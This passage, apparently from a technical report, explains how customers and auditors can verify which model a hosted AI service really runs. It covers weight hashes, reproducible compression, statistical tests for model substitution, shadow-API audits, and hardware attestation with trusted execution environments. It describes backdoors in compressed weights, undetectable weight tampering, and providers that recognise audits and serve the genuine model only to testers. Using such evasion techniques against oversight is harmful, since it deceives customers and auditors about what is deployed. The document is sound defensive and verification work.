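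A malicious release can also pass every check. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a project that makes image-recognition software. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, reports that the first malicious releases had valid attestations because the attackers had used the project's own release process. A later batch, uploaded with a leaked access token, had none. The attestations correctly recorded where the software came from and helped investigators separate the two batches, but they did not protect anyone who assumed that official software was safe.

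### Hashes for closed weights

The hospital has no access to its assistant's weights, so it relies on the root hash, R₁, that the auditor computed from the weight files in March. The auditor can link its test results to R₁ by signing a statement that the model with this root refused a certain share of dangerous requests. CoSAI counts such statements among its "property claims", which anyone can sign, not only the developer. The weights stay secret because nobody can reconstruct the files from R₁. If a different inspector hashes the provider's files in June and also gets R₁, the hospital knows that the auditor tested the same weights.

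This works only if the auditor computes the hash. Evaluators who test a model through an API never see its files, so they can only copy a value the developer gives them. The signed statement should also identify the system prompt, filters and sampling settings, because a hash of the weights could not have distinguished the variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested.

### Legitimate changes to the weights

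In the hospital's case, the June hash would not match R₁ even if the provider were honest, because it had fine-tuned the model in April and compressed it in May. CoSAI says that whoever produces a new version should sign it. A signature on the compressed files shows who published them, but not that they came from the audited model. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest publisher can validly sign a backdoored compressed file.

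A better check is to repeat the compression and compare hashes. To see whether outsiders could do this, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. For about three quarters of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available in principle. But none recorded all the details needed to repeat the compression exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the software build that produced a file.

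Those details matter because the same weights can compress to different bytes on different machines. Liu and Tsai compressed one model into four formats on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with another type of processor. Three of the four results differed between the machines. The software may round once or twice when it calculates a × b + c, depending on how someone compiles it, and that tiny difference can change the scale chosen for a whole block of weights. One compiler setting made all four results match across the machines, with no measurable loss of quality, but it was not the default.

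They also tried to reproduce eight published files from four Qwen models. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one. When they added the compiler setting and the format used for each part of the network, they reproduced seven on the Linux machine and five on the Apple one. They still needed the publisher's calibration statistics, which record how much each weight matters on sample text. When they recalculated these for one model from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. New files can therefore be made reproducible, but only if publishers keep and share much more than they do now.

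A verifier who accepts near matches may catch careless tampering, but closeness can't be the rule for deciding which versions an audit covers. Liu and Tsai also tested statistics designed to separate harmless rounding differences from tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a tamperer could hide up to about two million small, evenly spread edits. A targeted attack needed far fewer. By slightly changing the numbers that represent a single token, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the statistics detected it.

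Checking a random sample has a similar weakness. A publisher could build a Merkle tree over the N blocks of a compressed file and let a verifier recompute k of them. If someone has altered m blocks, the verifier finds at least one with probability of roughly

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ.

The model in Liu and Tsai's tests has about 4.3 million blocks in its main four-bit format. A verifier who recomputed 10,000 of them at random would have about a 21% chance of detecting tampering if 100 blocks had been altered, and only about a 0.2% chance if one had.

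Exact recomputation also does not show that the compressed model is safe. Liu and Tsai describe earlier research in which attackers prepared full-precision weights that behaved normally until someone compressed them. Anyone who repeated the compression would get the same bytes and the same harmful behaviour. Kadadekar found that compression can also weaken refusals by accident.

The hospital therefore needs a list of approved derivatives, which gives the hash of each later version, the version it came from, and the tests that someone ran on it. For the hospital's assistant, the list might look like this:

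| Month | Change | Root of the main model | Evidence needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | None | R₁ | The original audit |
| April | Fine-tuning on clinical material | R₂ | A new audit, because the fine-tuning may have changed any behaviour |
| May | Four-bit compression | R₃ | Recomputation from the R₂ files, and new tests of refusals |
| June | Router and second model added | R₃ | The second model's root, and tests of the service as a whole |

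The auditor or a regulator should sign the list, since a provider that controlled it could approve anything. Publishing each edition in a transparency log would prevent the signer from quietly adding a version after an incident.

Maintaining such a list is a lot of work. The publisher of one small Qwen model in Liu and Tsai's study offered it in 23 compressed formats, each with its own hash. A provider can limit the work by serving only one or two formats. Urgent repairs are harder to accommodate, because a provider that discovers a dangerous fault shouldn't have to wait for an audit before fixing it. The contract could allow the provider to run an unlisted version for a few days, as long as it records the new hash immediately and tells the hospital that the audit doesn't cover that version yet.

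## Testing a hosted model from outside

A list of approved versions helps only if someone can hash the files the provider is running. The hospital can't do that, but like any other customer it can send the assistant prompts and read the answers. Two sets of weights usually produce at least slightly different answers on average, so a tester can check whether the answers match those expected from the claimed model without asking the model for its name.

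### Comparing two sets of answers

Because the server picks words partly at random, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, propose comparing many answers at once. Suppose a provider claims to serve Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. The tester then takes four steps:

1. Choose some prompts, such as the first hundred characters of 25 Wikipedia articles, for the model to continue.
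2. Collect ten completions of each prompt from the service, and ten more from a copy of the published weights with the same sampling settings.
3. Measure how similar the completions are within each set and between the two sets.
4. Shuffle the completions between the sets many times, and count how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the real ones did.

The measure in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let P be the distribution of answers from the reference weights and Q the distribution from the service. Let a and a′ be two reference answers, b and b′ two answers from the service, and k the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. Then

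MMD(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where E means the average. If the distributions match, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If they differ, answers tend to resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source, and the MMD rises. For k, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. This is crude, since one extra word shifts everything after it, but it needed fewer samples than the more elaborate measures they tried.

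In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantized and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time, but the rate varied widely. When the tester could see only characters, not tokens, as with many APIs, the test always detected a four-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B but detected an eight-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. The missed eight-bit copies matter less to the hospital because Kadadekar found that four-bit formats caused most of the damage to refusals. The test detected swaps between unrelated models every time, and swaps within the Llama family about three quarters of the time.

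It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning on computer code changed the Wikipedia completions enough to be detectable. The provider's April fine-tuning might therefore have been detectable even with prompts unrelated to medicine.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested nine companies' endpoints for four Llama models, 31 endpoints in all. To avoid penalising ordinary rounding, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers fitted neither the full-precision weights nor a standard 16-bit version. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and several of Amazon's failed too, while Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together's all passed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

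An endpoint can fail the test even if the provider hasn't substituted another model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. But its sample completions were unusually repetitive, which different sampling settings could cause even with the right weights. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and the team published its code and a million completions, so a sceptic can repeat much of the work.

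### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider can save money without replacing the model for every request. Suppose it sends a share q of requests to a cheaper model whose answers have distribution R. The customer then receives answers from the mixture

Q = (1 − q)P + qR.

The similarity measure k amounts to describing each answer by a list of numerical features. Let μ be the average list for a distribution. Averages mix in the same proportions as the answers, so

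μ(P) − μ(Q) = q[μ(P) − μ(R)].

The distance between the service and the reference therefore shrinks in proportion to q. The MMD as defined above is the square of that distance, so it shrinks in proportion to q². The random error in the estimated MMD, when the distributions match, falls only in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples. To stand out from that error, a discrepancy proportional to q² needs

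N ∝ 1/q².

If 250 completions are enough to detect complete substitution, detecting 10% substitution takes about 25,000, and detecting 1% takes about 2.5 million. On the most expensive endpoint in the Llama audit, 250 short completions cost $0.14, so the larger tests would cost about $14 and $1,400. Even the hospital could afford the $14 test, but it has harder problems than cost. The provider could easily notice 25,000 requests to continue the same 25 paragraphs, and it may legitimately update something before the tester has finished.

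A tester would have needed about 16,000 times as many samples to detect Anthropic's routing error at its initial rate of 0.8% as to detect complete substitution, and about 40 times as many at its 16% peak. The rule also assumes that each request has the same chance of being misrouted. Because Anthropic's routing was sticky, a tester with one account might have had almost every request misrouted, or none. Spreading the requests over many accounts reduces this problem.

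The quadratic rule is too pessimistic when the substitute has a habit that the claimed model lacks. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, exploit this with IRIS, an audit that asks a service for random digits, coin flips and similar strings. Suppose the substitute gives some telltale answer with probability t, and the claimed model never does. The chance of seeing no telltale answer in n queries is

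(1 − qt)ⁿ,

so the number of queries needed grows roughly as 1/q. If t is 0.4, a tester who wants a 95% chance of detection needs six queries for complete substitution and 74 for 10% substitution. In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, for pairs of models that differed enough to be usable. It could also estimate the share that went to a known substitute. But a lightly compressed copy rarely gives answers that the original never gives, so for such copies the quadratic rule is the safer guide.

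### An audit of unofficial resellers

Resellers can substitute one model for another because the developer's safeguards against substitution don't reach the resellers' customers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't offer it. These services don't document where requests go. The study identified 17 of them, used in 187 research papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. If a service sent a paper's requests to a different model, the paper reports its results under the wrong model's name.

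The team tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models on each of three popular services. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends carefully designed queries and finds the known model whose responses are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed because their closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the right model, but much more loosely than the official API did. On two services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

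Chance is a poor explanation for so many failures. When the researchers ran LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones and missed 5% of substitutes. With a 3% false alarm rate, we would expect fewer than one failure among 24 honest endpoints. Some of the services were very likely not supplying the models they sold.

The individual matches are less certain. Among the eleven failures, an endpoint labelled GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o and one labelled GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, but a reseller would have no obvious reason to substitute a larger model. Another endpoint, labelled "deepseek-chat", matched an older model that DeepSeek had once served under that name. The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only about two to eight percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, which is hard to believe of a nine-billion-parameter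 model. LLMmap may have named the wrong substitute, or the services may have sent different requests to different models.

Zhang and colleagues write that a match with another model is evidence of what is running, but not proof, and that a mismatch does not establish what the operator intended. They also ran Model Equality Testing. When an endpoint passes both tests, they report no evidence of substitution but don't treat the endpoint as proven genuine. They don't extend their findings to the 14 services they did not test.

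The most worrying result for a hospital is that Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly on medical questions even though LLMmap matched it to its claimed identity on all three services. Its accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, fell from 83.8% on the official API to about 37%. The researchers suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. Whatever the cause, a hospital that checked only the model's identity would have accepted a service that got most of the medical questions wrong, so it should also test the behaviour it needs.

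### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Enough of these biases form a behavioural fingerprint, a statistical pattern in a model's outputs that a tester can use to recognise it. Bruckner gave ten such tasks, including naming a colour and flipping a coin, to 165 models in four languages, and the 326,000 requests cost $34.44 in total.

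Bruckner compares two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D(P, Q) = S(M) − ½S(P) − ½S(Q),

where M is the average of the two distributions and S is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common, as with one model that always picks 42 and another that always picks 47. Bruckner averages D over all the questions. The median distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.14, compared with 0.46 for different models.

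To verify a claimed identity, the tester sets a maximum acceptable distance from the reference fingerprint. A stricter limit catches more substitutes but wrongly flags more genuine models. When the limit was set to make these two error rates equal, each was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language, and about 9.5% with 240 one-word answers, 15 for each of 16 combinations. The smaller test costs a few cents at most, but if its errors were independent, a hospital that ran it every day would get about 35 false alarms a year from an honest provider. The test is useful for deciding when to run a more thorough one, but it is much too weak to justify cancelling a contract.

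The serving stack also affects the fingerprint. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and the median distance between their fingerprints was 0.23. Ten of these pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Even GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure was 0.39 away from GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service. Some of these providers may have been serving altered models, but updates, authorised compression and software differences could also produce these distances. The method excludes models that always reason before they answer, along with some flagship models that used many more tokens than their one-word answers required.

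### Listing the permitted configurations

These tests assume that an honest provider always runs the model in the same way as the reference copy, which is often untrue in practice. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an honest service for Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations taken from the model card and common practice. Some changed the system prompt or sampling settings, and others switched the model's reasoning on or off. Model Equality Testing and IRIS rejected the honest service in every audit where reasoning was switched off.

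Collecting more data makes this problem worse. With enough samples, a good test will detect any difference from the reference, whether or not the provider was entitled to make it. When Lu and colleagues compared services against only the default configuration, the average rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they quadrupled the size of the audit.

Their alternative, CertClaim, makes the permitted configurations part of the claim. They designed it for coding agents, which are models that read, edit and run software, and it works as follows:

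1. List the configurations that the provider may use. Each fixes the sampling settings, reasoning mode, system prompt and numerical format.
2. Run the genuine model in each configuration on coding tasks and record how it behaves.
3. Give the service similar tasks. For each configuration g, compute a p-value p(g), the probability that the genuine model in that configuration would look at least this unusual.
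4. Reject the provider's claim only if every p-value is 5% or less, that is, if

max p(g) ≤ 0.05.

This limits false accusations because an honest service is running in one of the listed configurations, and its p-value for that configuration will be 5% or less at most 5% of the time. The largest p-value cannot be smaller than that one, so the 5% limit holds regardless of the number of configurations or the size of the audit.

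CertClaim combines several kinds of evidence, such as how the agent alternates between editing and testing, how many calls it makes, and how it answers separate short probes. All the evidence has to fit the same permitted configuration. Otherwise a compressed copy could pass by matching one permitted configuration in its behavior on the task and a different one in its probe answers.

| Method | Queries in one audit | Reported errors | Settings without clearly more than 5% false accusations, in Lu and colleagues' tests |
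|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 completions | Missed a median of 22.6% of altered models, with 5% false alarms | 1 of 18 |
| LLMmap | 8 in its original design; Zhang, Jiang and colleagues advise at least 24 | Missed 5% of substitutes, with 3% false alarms | 11 of 18 |
| IRIS | Calculated before each audit | Missed 15% of cases of 30% substitution, with 1.7% false alarms | 7 of 18 |
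| One-word fingerprints | 240 one-word answers | 9.5% of each kind | Not tested |
| CertClaim | Six agent sessions, plus short probes | Missed 3.0% of substitutes, with 1% false alarms | 18 of 18 |

The error rates in the third column come from different experiments with different substitutes, so they give only a rough ranking. The last column is a fairer comparison, but Lu and colleagues ran it themselves and judged the older methods under conditions they were not designed for. They found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 14.6% of honest services even when the model was in its default configuration, far more than the 3% in the shadow API study. The higher rate would produce three or four false failures among that study's 24 endpoints, still well short of eleven.

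CertClaim did worst on models made by blending the claimed weights with those of a closely related model. On Devstral, a small open coding model, it missed many of these blends because they changed the agent's behaviour less than some permitted configurations did. Lu and colleagues also prove that a longer list of permitted configurations can only make substitutes harder to detect.

Whoever writes the list of permitted configurations therefore has a lot of power. Lu and colleagues had listed switching reasoning off as permitted, so when a test rejected a service with that setting, they counted the rejection as a false accusation. The hospital might want such a service rejected. If the March audit covered the assistant with reasoning on, switching it off could do to the assistant what the researchers suspect happened to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The contract should list only configurations that somebody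 has tested for the hospital's purposes, and the provider shouldn't be able to add to the list on its own.

### Providers that recognise the test

All of these methods assume that the provider treats the tester like any other customer. The main objection is that a provider could send only recognised test prompts to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues described. They tried several software methods against compressed copies, random partial substitution and providers that evaded benchmarks. Methods that looked only at the text did poorly against subtle or adaptive substitution. Log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next words, gave stronger evidence, but many services don't return them. Cai and colleagues considered secure hardware as a possible remedy, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

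A provider that recognises every test request can answer those requests with the claimed model and serve other users a different one. The tester's samples then have the same distribution as samples from an honest service, so any statistical test will fail the two services equally often.

Partial recognition is less damaging, but still serious. Suppose the provider would otherwise replace the model for a share q of requests, but recognises a share r of the test requests and answers those honestly. The tester then sees substitution in a share q(1 − r) of the samples. By the earlier rule, the number of samples needed grows by a factor of

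1/(1 − r)².

If a provider recognises 90% of the test requests and sends them to the genuine model, the tester needs about 100 times as many requests. CertClaim's short probes are vulnerable to this tactic. When the genuine model answered half of one set of probes, the detection rate for a four-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B fell to 15%. Substitutes that behaved differently during the coding tasks themselves were still detected every time.

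*Trust from afar* studied the same problem using GPT-2 and found that detection depends mainly on which challenges the tester sends, and less on how someone has modified the model. One simulated provider switched models to defeat challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single challenge of mixed types exposed it. A model with a backdoor passed every ordinary kind of challenge. A single query designed around the trigger exposed it, but a real tester would rarely know the trigger. The study concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out switching during an audit, and it suggests adding a cryptographic proof to each response.

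### What unannounced sampling recovers

A provider can switch models for a test only if the test looks different from ordinary use. To measure how different their own audits looked, Lu and colleagues gave a simple text classifier ten leaked audits and set it to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary requests as audits. It recognised at least 99.6% of audits built from invented tasks. When the audit tasks were real problems from the same software projects that other users were working on, it recognised at most 1.1%, no better than guessing.

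The hospital should therefore test the assistant with questions like those its doctors ask, sent from its normal account at random times. Random timing matters because a provider may switch models only when demand is high. If it does so in 10% of hours, tests in 22 randomly chosen hours have about a 90% chance of including at least one hour when the substitute is running. Each test still has to be large enough to detect the substitute. The prompts should also vary, since doctors don't usually send the same question ten times. Bruckner argues that questions with one-word answers are easy to disguise, because there are endless ways to ask for a random colour, but leaves it to later work to test whether the fingerprint survives rewording.

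The hospital can do even better by saving its ordinary requests and answers, then picking some at random to test. The provider could not have treated those requests specially, because nobody had chosen them when it answered. For each one, an auditor with the reference weights could generate 99 more answers using the same system prompt and settings, score all 100 by the same formula, and see where the service's answer ranks. If the service ran the claimed model as agreed, every rank is equally likely, apart from ties. CertClaim uses ranks similarly for open models, though with prompts written for the test. The hospital would have to protect patients' information, for example by having the auditor work on its premises.

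Such a sample can give an unbiased picture of how the provider treated the hospital during that period. It doesn't show how the provider treats other customers, and a small sample will miss a low rate of substitution. A provider that knows the hospital checks the answers might give it the promised model and give a cheaper one to a clinic that doesn't check.

### Where the reference answers come from

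A tester can download an open model's weights and generate as many reference answers as the test needs, but reference answers for a closed model have to come from the company that made it, usually through its API. Comparing against the company's answers works well for catching a dishonest reseller. If a shadow API claims to sell GPT-5, its answers should match those from OpenAI, whatever OpenAI is running under that name. But the same comparison can't show that OpenAI's service runs the model described in its system card, because both sets of answers would come from OpenAI.

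Some makers might agree to help. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that an auditor train a small add-on for each claimed model. The add-on slightly shifts the choice of words in the reasoning summaries that users see, and the auditor can later check for this pattern with a secret key. The pattern is evidence about where the summary came from, but a provider could generate the summary with one model and the answer with another.

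The hospital can avoid part of the problem by using the March audit. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference answers can come from an earlier date on the same service. If the auditor kept a large set of answers in March, with the prompts and settings, a June test could show whether the assistant's behaviour had changed, even if nobody outside the company had ever seen the weights. Given the assistant's fine-tuning, compression and new router, a sensitive test should find a difference. The size of that difference would not show whether the assistant had become less safe, so the auditor would have to repeat the March refusal tests. Across the Llama endpoints, the MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed on a coding benchmark. And if the provider had recognised the auditor in March and served a better model, the saved answers would have come from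 a model that the hospital had never been offered.

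## Hardware attestation of the running model

A provider can pass an outside test with a model that it never gives to customers, because an answer doesn't show which machine or program produced it. Hardware attestation provides this evidence by having a processor in the provider's server sign a report about the software loaded on it, using a key that the provider is not supposed to be able to extract. The hospital's software can demand a report every time it connects, so the provider gains nothing by recognising auditors and running the tested model only for them.

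The report would be of little use if the provider could change the software right after it was issued. The software therefore runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the processor shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the provider's administrators. Current TEEs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, shield a whole virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) and encrypt its memory. Language models also need graphics processors (GPUs), so Cai and colleagues pair such a virtual machine with a GPU in a corresponding protected mode, which NVIDIA calls Confidential Computing. Data sent between the two is encrypted.

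### From loading the software to checking the report

Suppose the provider runs the hospital's compressed June model, whose weight files have the root hash R₃, in a TEE. Cai and colleagues describe how to build such a service. With a random challenge added, it works as follows:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the core of its operating system, a small startup program and their settings.
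2. The startup program checks the disk, which holds the rest of the software, against a hash in those settings.
3. The inference program, which runs the model, hashes the weight files and stops unless the result is R₃. It also creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
4. The hospital's software sends a fresh random number n, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the software measurement m and a value computed from n and the program's public key K.
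6. The hospital's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, compares m with the expected value, and confirms that the report contains the right n and K.

The measurement m is a running hash. Each time the processor measures a new item x, it replaces the old value with

m′ = H(m ∘ H(x)),

where H is a hash function and ∘ joins values end to end. Changing any item, or the order of the items, changes the final value. The signed report then has roughly the form

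Sign(m, H(K ∘ n)).

The GPU produces a report of its own, which the hospital's software must also check.

In this design the processor measures only the inference program, and that program checks the weights. If the provider removed the check, the processor would still sign a valid report, but with a different m. Someone other than the provider therefore has to read the program's code, build it and publish the expected m, so Cai and colleagues require the program to be open source, though the weights can stay secret. If nobody outside the company knows the right hash for the weights, the program can still show that the same name always refers to the same hash. The hospital has stronger evidence than this, because R₃ is on the auditor's list of approved versions.

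### Tying the report to the answer

A valid signature and a fresh n show that a TEE with the right software is running somewhere, but not that it answered the hospital's question. The provider could produce reports on one genuine server and answer customers from ordinary servers running a cheaper model.

The public key K in the report prevents this. The hospital's software encrypts its questions using K, and only the program inside the TEE has the private key needed to read them. An ordinary server can pass the encrypted messages along, but it can't read a question or produce an answer that the hospital's software will accept.

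The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the same safeguard in a draft standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. The standard is for developers who let customers run a secret model on the customers' own machines. A key service sends the customer's server a single-use challenge and checks the report it returns. The service then encrypts the key that unlocks the weights to the public key in that report, so a server that forwards somebody else's valid report can't use the key it receives. In a demonstration, the service released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement. The demonstration used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it tested the decision rule but not the hardware. The standard keeps unapproved software from running the model, but it doesn't solve the hospital's problem, because a provider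 could still serve another model under the same name.

An encrypted session leaves no lasting proof. If a patient is harmed in June and a regulator investigates in September, the hospital can produce its own copy of the conversation, but it could have edited that copy. Lasting proof requires signing each answer inside the TEE, together with the question and the model's hash.

### What to measure besides the weights

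A report limited to the weights would miss a change to the system prompt like the one to Grok's. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, shows that a provider can also change a model's behaviour without touching the weights or the prompt. Suppose the model gives the next word w probability P(w), and the provider would prefer Q(w). The server can multiply each probability by

Q(w) / P(w),

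as long as the model gives some probability to every word the provider wants. For example, if a medical assistant would name each of two equivalent drugs half the time, factors of 1.6 and 0.4 make it name one of them 80% of the time. A different model with those preferences would produce exactly the same answers, so no amount of testing from outside could tell the two arrangements apart.

Camargo proposes that the TEE sign a statement about the whole serving stack:

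Sign(H(W), H(I), H(S), H(C), t).

W stands for the weights, I for the rules for steering and filtering, S for the sampling settings, C for the serving code and t for the time. A longer version adds separate hashes for the system prompt, the sources the server retrieves text from, and any steering applied to the network's internal activity. The provider would record changes in a tamper-evident log. The provider could keep the contents secret from the public while letting authorised auditors read them.

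This is the right list for the hospital, but it is still only a proposal. Camargo built no prototype and does not claim that any major provider secretly steers its model. The statement includes a time but not the hospital's random number or the session key, so on its own it would not connect the settings to an answer. One steering rule can also treat groups of users differently without changing the hash, so somebody has to read the rule. Camargo acknowledges that attestation can establish that a policy ran, but not that the policy is fair or lawful.

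A fuller measurement would also help with some honest mistakes. During Anthropic's 2025 routing error, customers whose software checked the configuration could have rejected the wrong servers. The check would have missed the compiler bug, because the faulty program was the one the company meant to run.

If the hospital's router runs outside the TEE, it can't read the doctor's encrypted question and so can't use it to choose a model. The provider would also have to move the router inside a TEE and have it accept only approved models.

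### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Its main purpose is privacy, but checking which model is running would require the same steps. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records measurements of all the code on its servers in a public append-only log. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match an entry in that log can decrypt it. The machines that distribute requests among the servers don't have the keys to read them.

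Apple also publishes the software images for researchers to inspect, and tools for running a version of the server software on a Mac. It promises to release each image within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out first. The device does the checking automatically, which matters because hardly any user would compare hashes by hand.

The log makes it hard for Apple to give one person secretly altered software, since that person's device would refuse any server whose software is not in the log. But Apple decides what to log and when. The device checks only that the software has been made public, so it could accept a model that nobody has tested. For the hospital's purpose, the log would also have to identify each set of weights, and the device would have to check those weights against the auditor's list.

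Until June 2026, Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centres for Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says it then extended the system to Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Intel's TDX and Google's Titan security chip as the three layers of hardware trust there. Google Cloud adds that the software on the host machines is open source. If a device requires valid evidence from all three layers, a forger would have to defeat each of them, which is safer than trusting one company's chip. However, Google also helped build the models, so it is not a neutral host.

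### Binding an audit result to a model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for evaluators to tie a test result to model weights they never see. The audit runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The developer sends encrypted weights, the auditor sends encrypted test questions and code, and neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the tests and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the result. The signed statement goes into a public transparency log.

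When a user later connects to the service, another TEE loads the model, hashes it and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the log. Otherwise, it signs each answer together with the question, the model's hash and the audit result. The hospital could keep these signed answers and show them to a regulator.

A TEE can also compress the model and sign a statement that the files with root R₃ came from those with root R₂, so outsiders would not have to reproduce the compressed files. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then audit the compressed model and deploy the full one. That is risky because compression can change which requests a model refuses. In their tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, though the two also had different limits on text length.

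The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's summary gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without a TEE. Most of the extra cost comes from the missing GPU, since the TEE itself only roughly doubled the cost.

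### How much speed attestation costs

TEEs with GPUs have far less overhead. Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 with and without TEE protection. With one request at a time, the protection reduced throughput from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15.4%. With 64 requests at once, throughput fell from 971 to 943, or 2.9%. The 2.9% figure matters more to a provider, which serves many users at once. The wait for the first token grew by 9% with one request and by 16% with 64.

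Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger slowdown on the same kind of GPU. Throughput for two models fell by 15.0% and 17.5% relative to the unprotected speed. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, protected speed. The first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced the losses on a newer GPU, the B200. Each time the main processor gives the GPU a piece of work, encryption adds about 12 microseconds. In one test the server did this about 185 times for every step of generation, which adds

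185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms.

The measured time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, close to the prediction. Bundling the pieces of work removes most of this increase. There is also overhead when several GPUs share a model, because they have to encrypt what they send one another.

| Test | GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | One H100 | 2.9% to 15.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% |
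| Asad and Grunseid, Qwen3-8B with standard software | One B200 | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, Qwen2.5-72B with modified software | One B200 | Under 1% for typical requests |
| Asad and Grunseid, MiniMax-M2.7 with modified software | Eight B200s | About 3% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they also publish unfavorable results. The 3% figure is for answers of about 2,000 tokens. With 256-token answers, the loss on the same eight GPUs was about 14%, which is more relevant to a hospital whose doctors want short replies. They did not measure how long it takes to start the protected machine and check its report. Even so, a provider with well-configured software can't plausibly cite the performance loss as a reason to refuse attestation.

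### Chip makers' keys and physical access

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip maker. Each chip's signing key has a certificate that traces back to a key the chip maker holds. Anyone who obtained the maker's key, or extracted the signing key from a single chip, could sign a report about software that was not running. The hospital would still see a valid signature and the expected measurement.

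TEEs are strongest against attackers who work through software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes them as designed to resist attackers such as someone who controls the operating system. In 2025, academic researchers published several attacks that rely on physical access to a server. Some recovered keys that sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker produce a convincing report for an unprotected machine.

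Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not designed to resist such attacks. That answer is reasonable for a company that rents a server in a well-guarded data centre and worries about other tenants. It reassures the hospital much less, because a provider that owns its servers is under suspicion and also has physical access to them. The hospital gets better evidence if the provider rents from a separate cloud company, since the provider would then need that company's help or a way into its building to carry out the attack.

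Chip makers and customers can respond to a known flaw by rejecting reports from affected software. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this includes vulnerable versions of the firmware, the low-level software built into the machine, because the measurements cover it. Rejecting reports works less well if the flaw is in the hardware, or if nobody knows that an attacker has taken a key.

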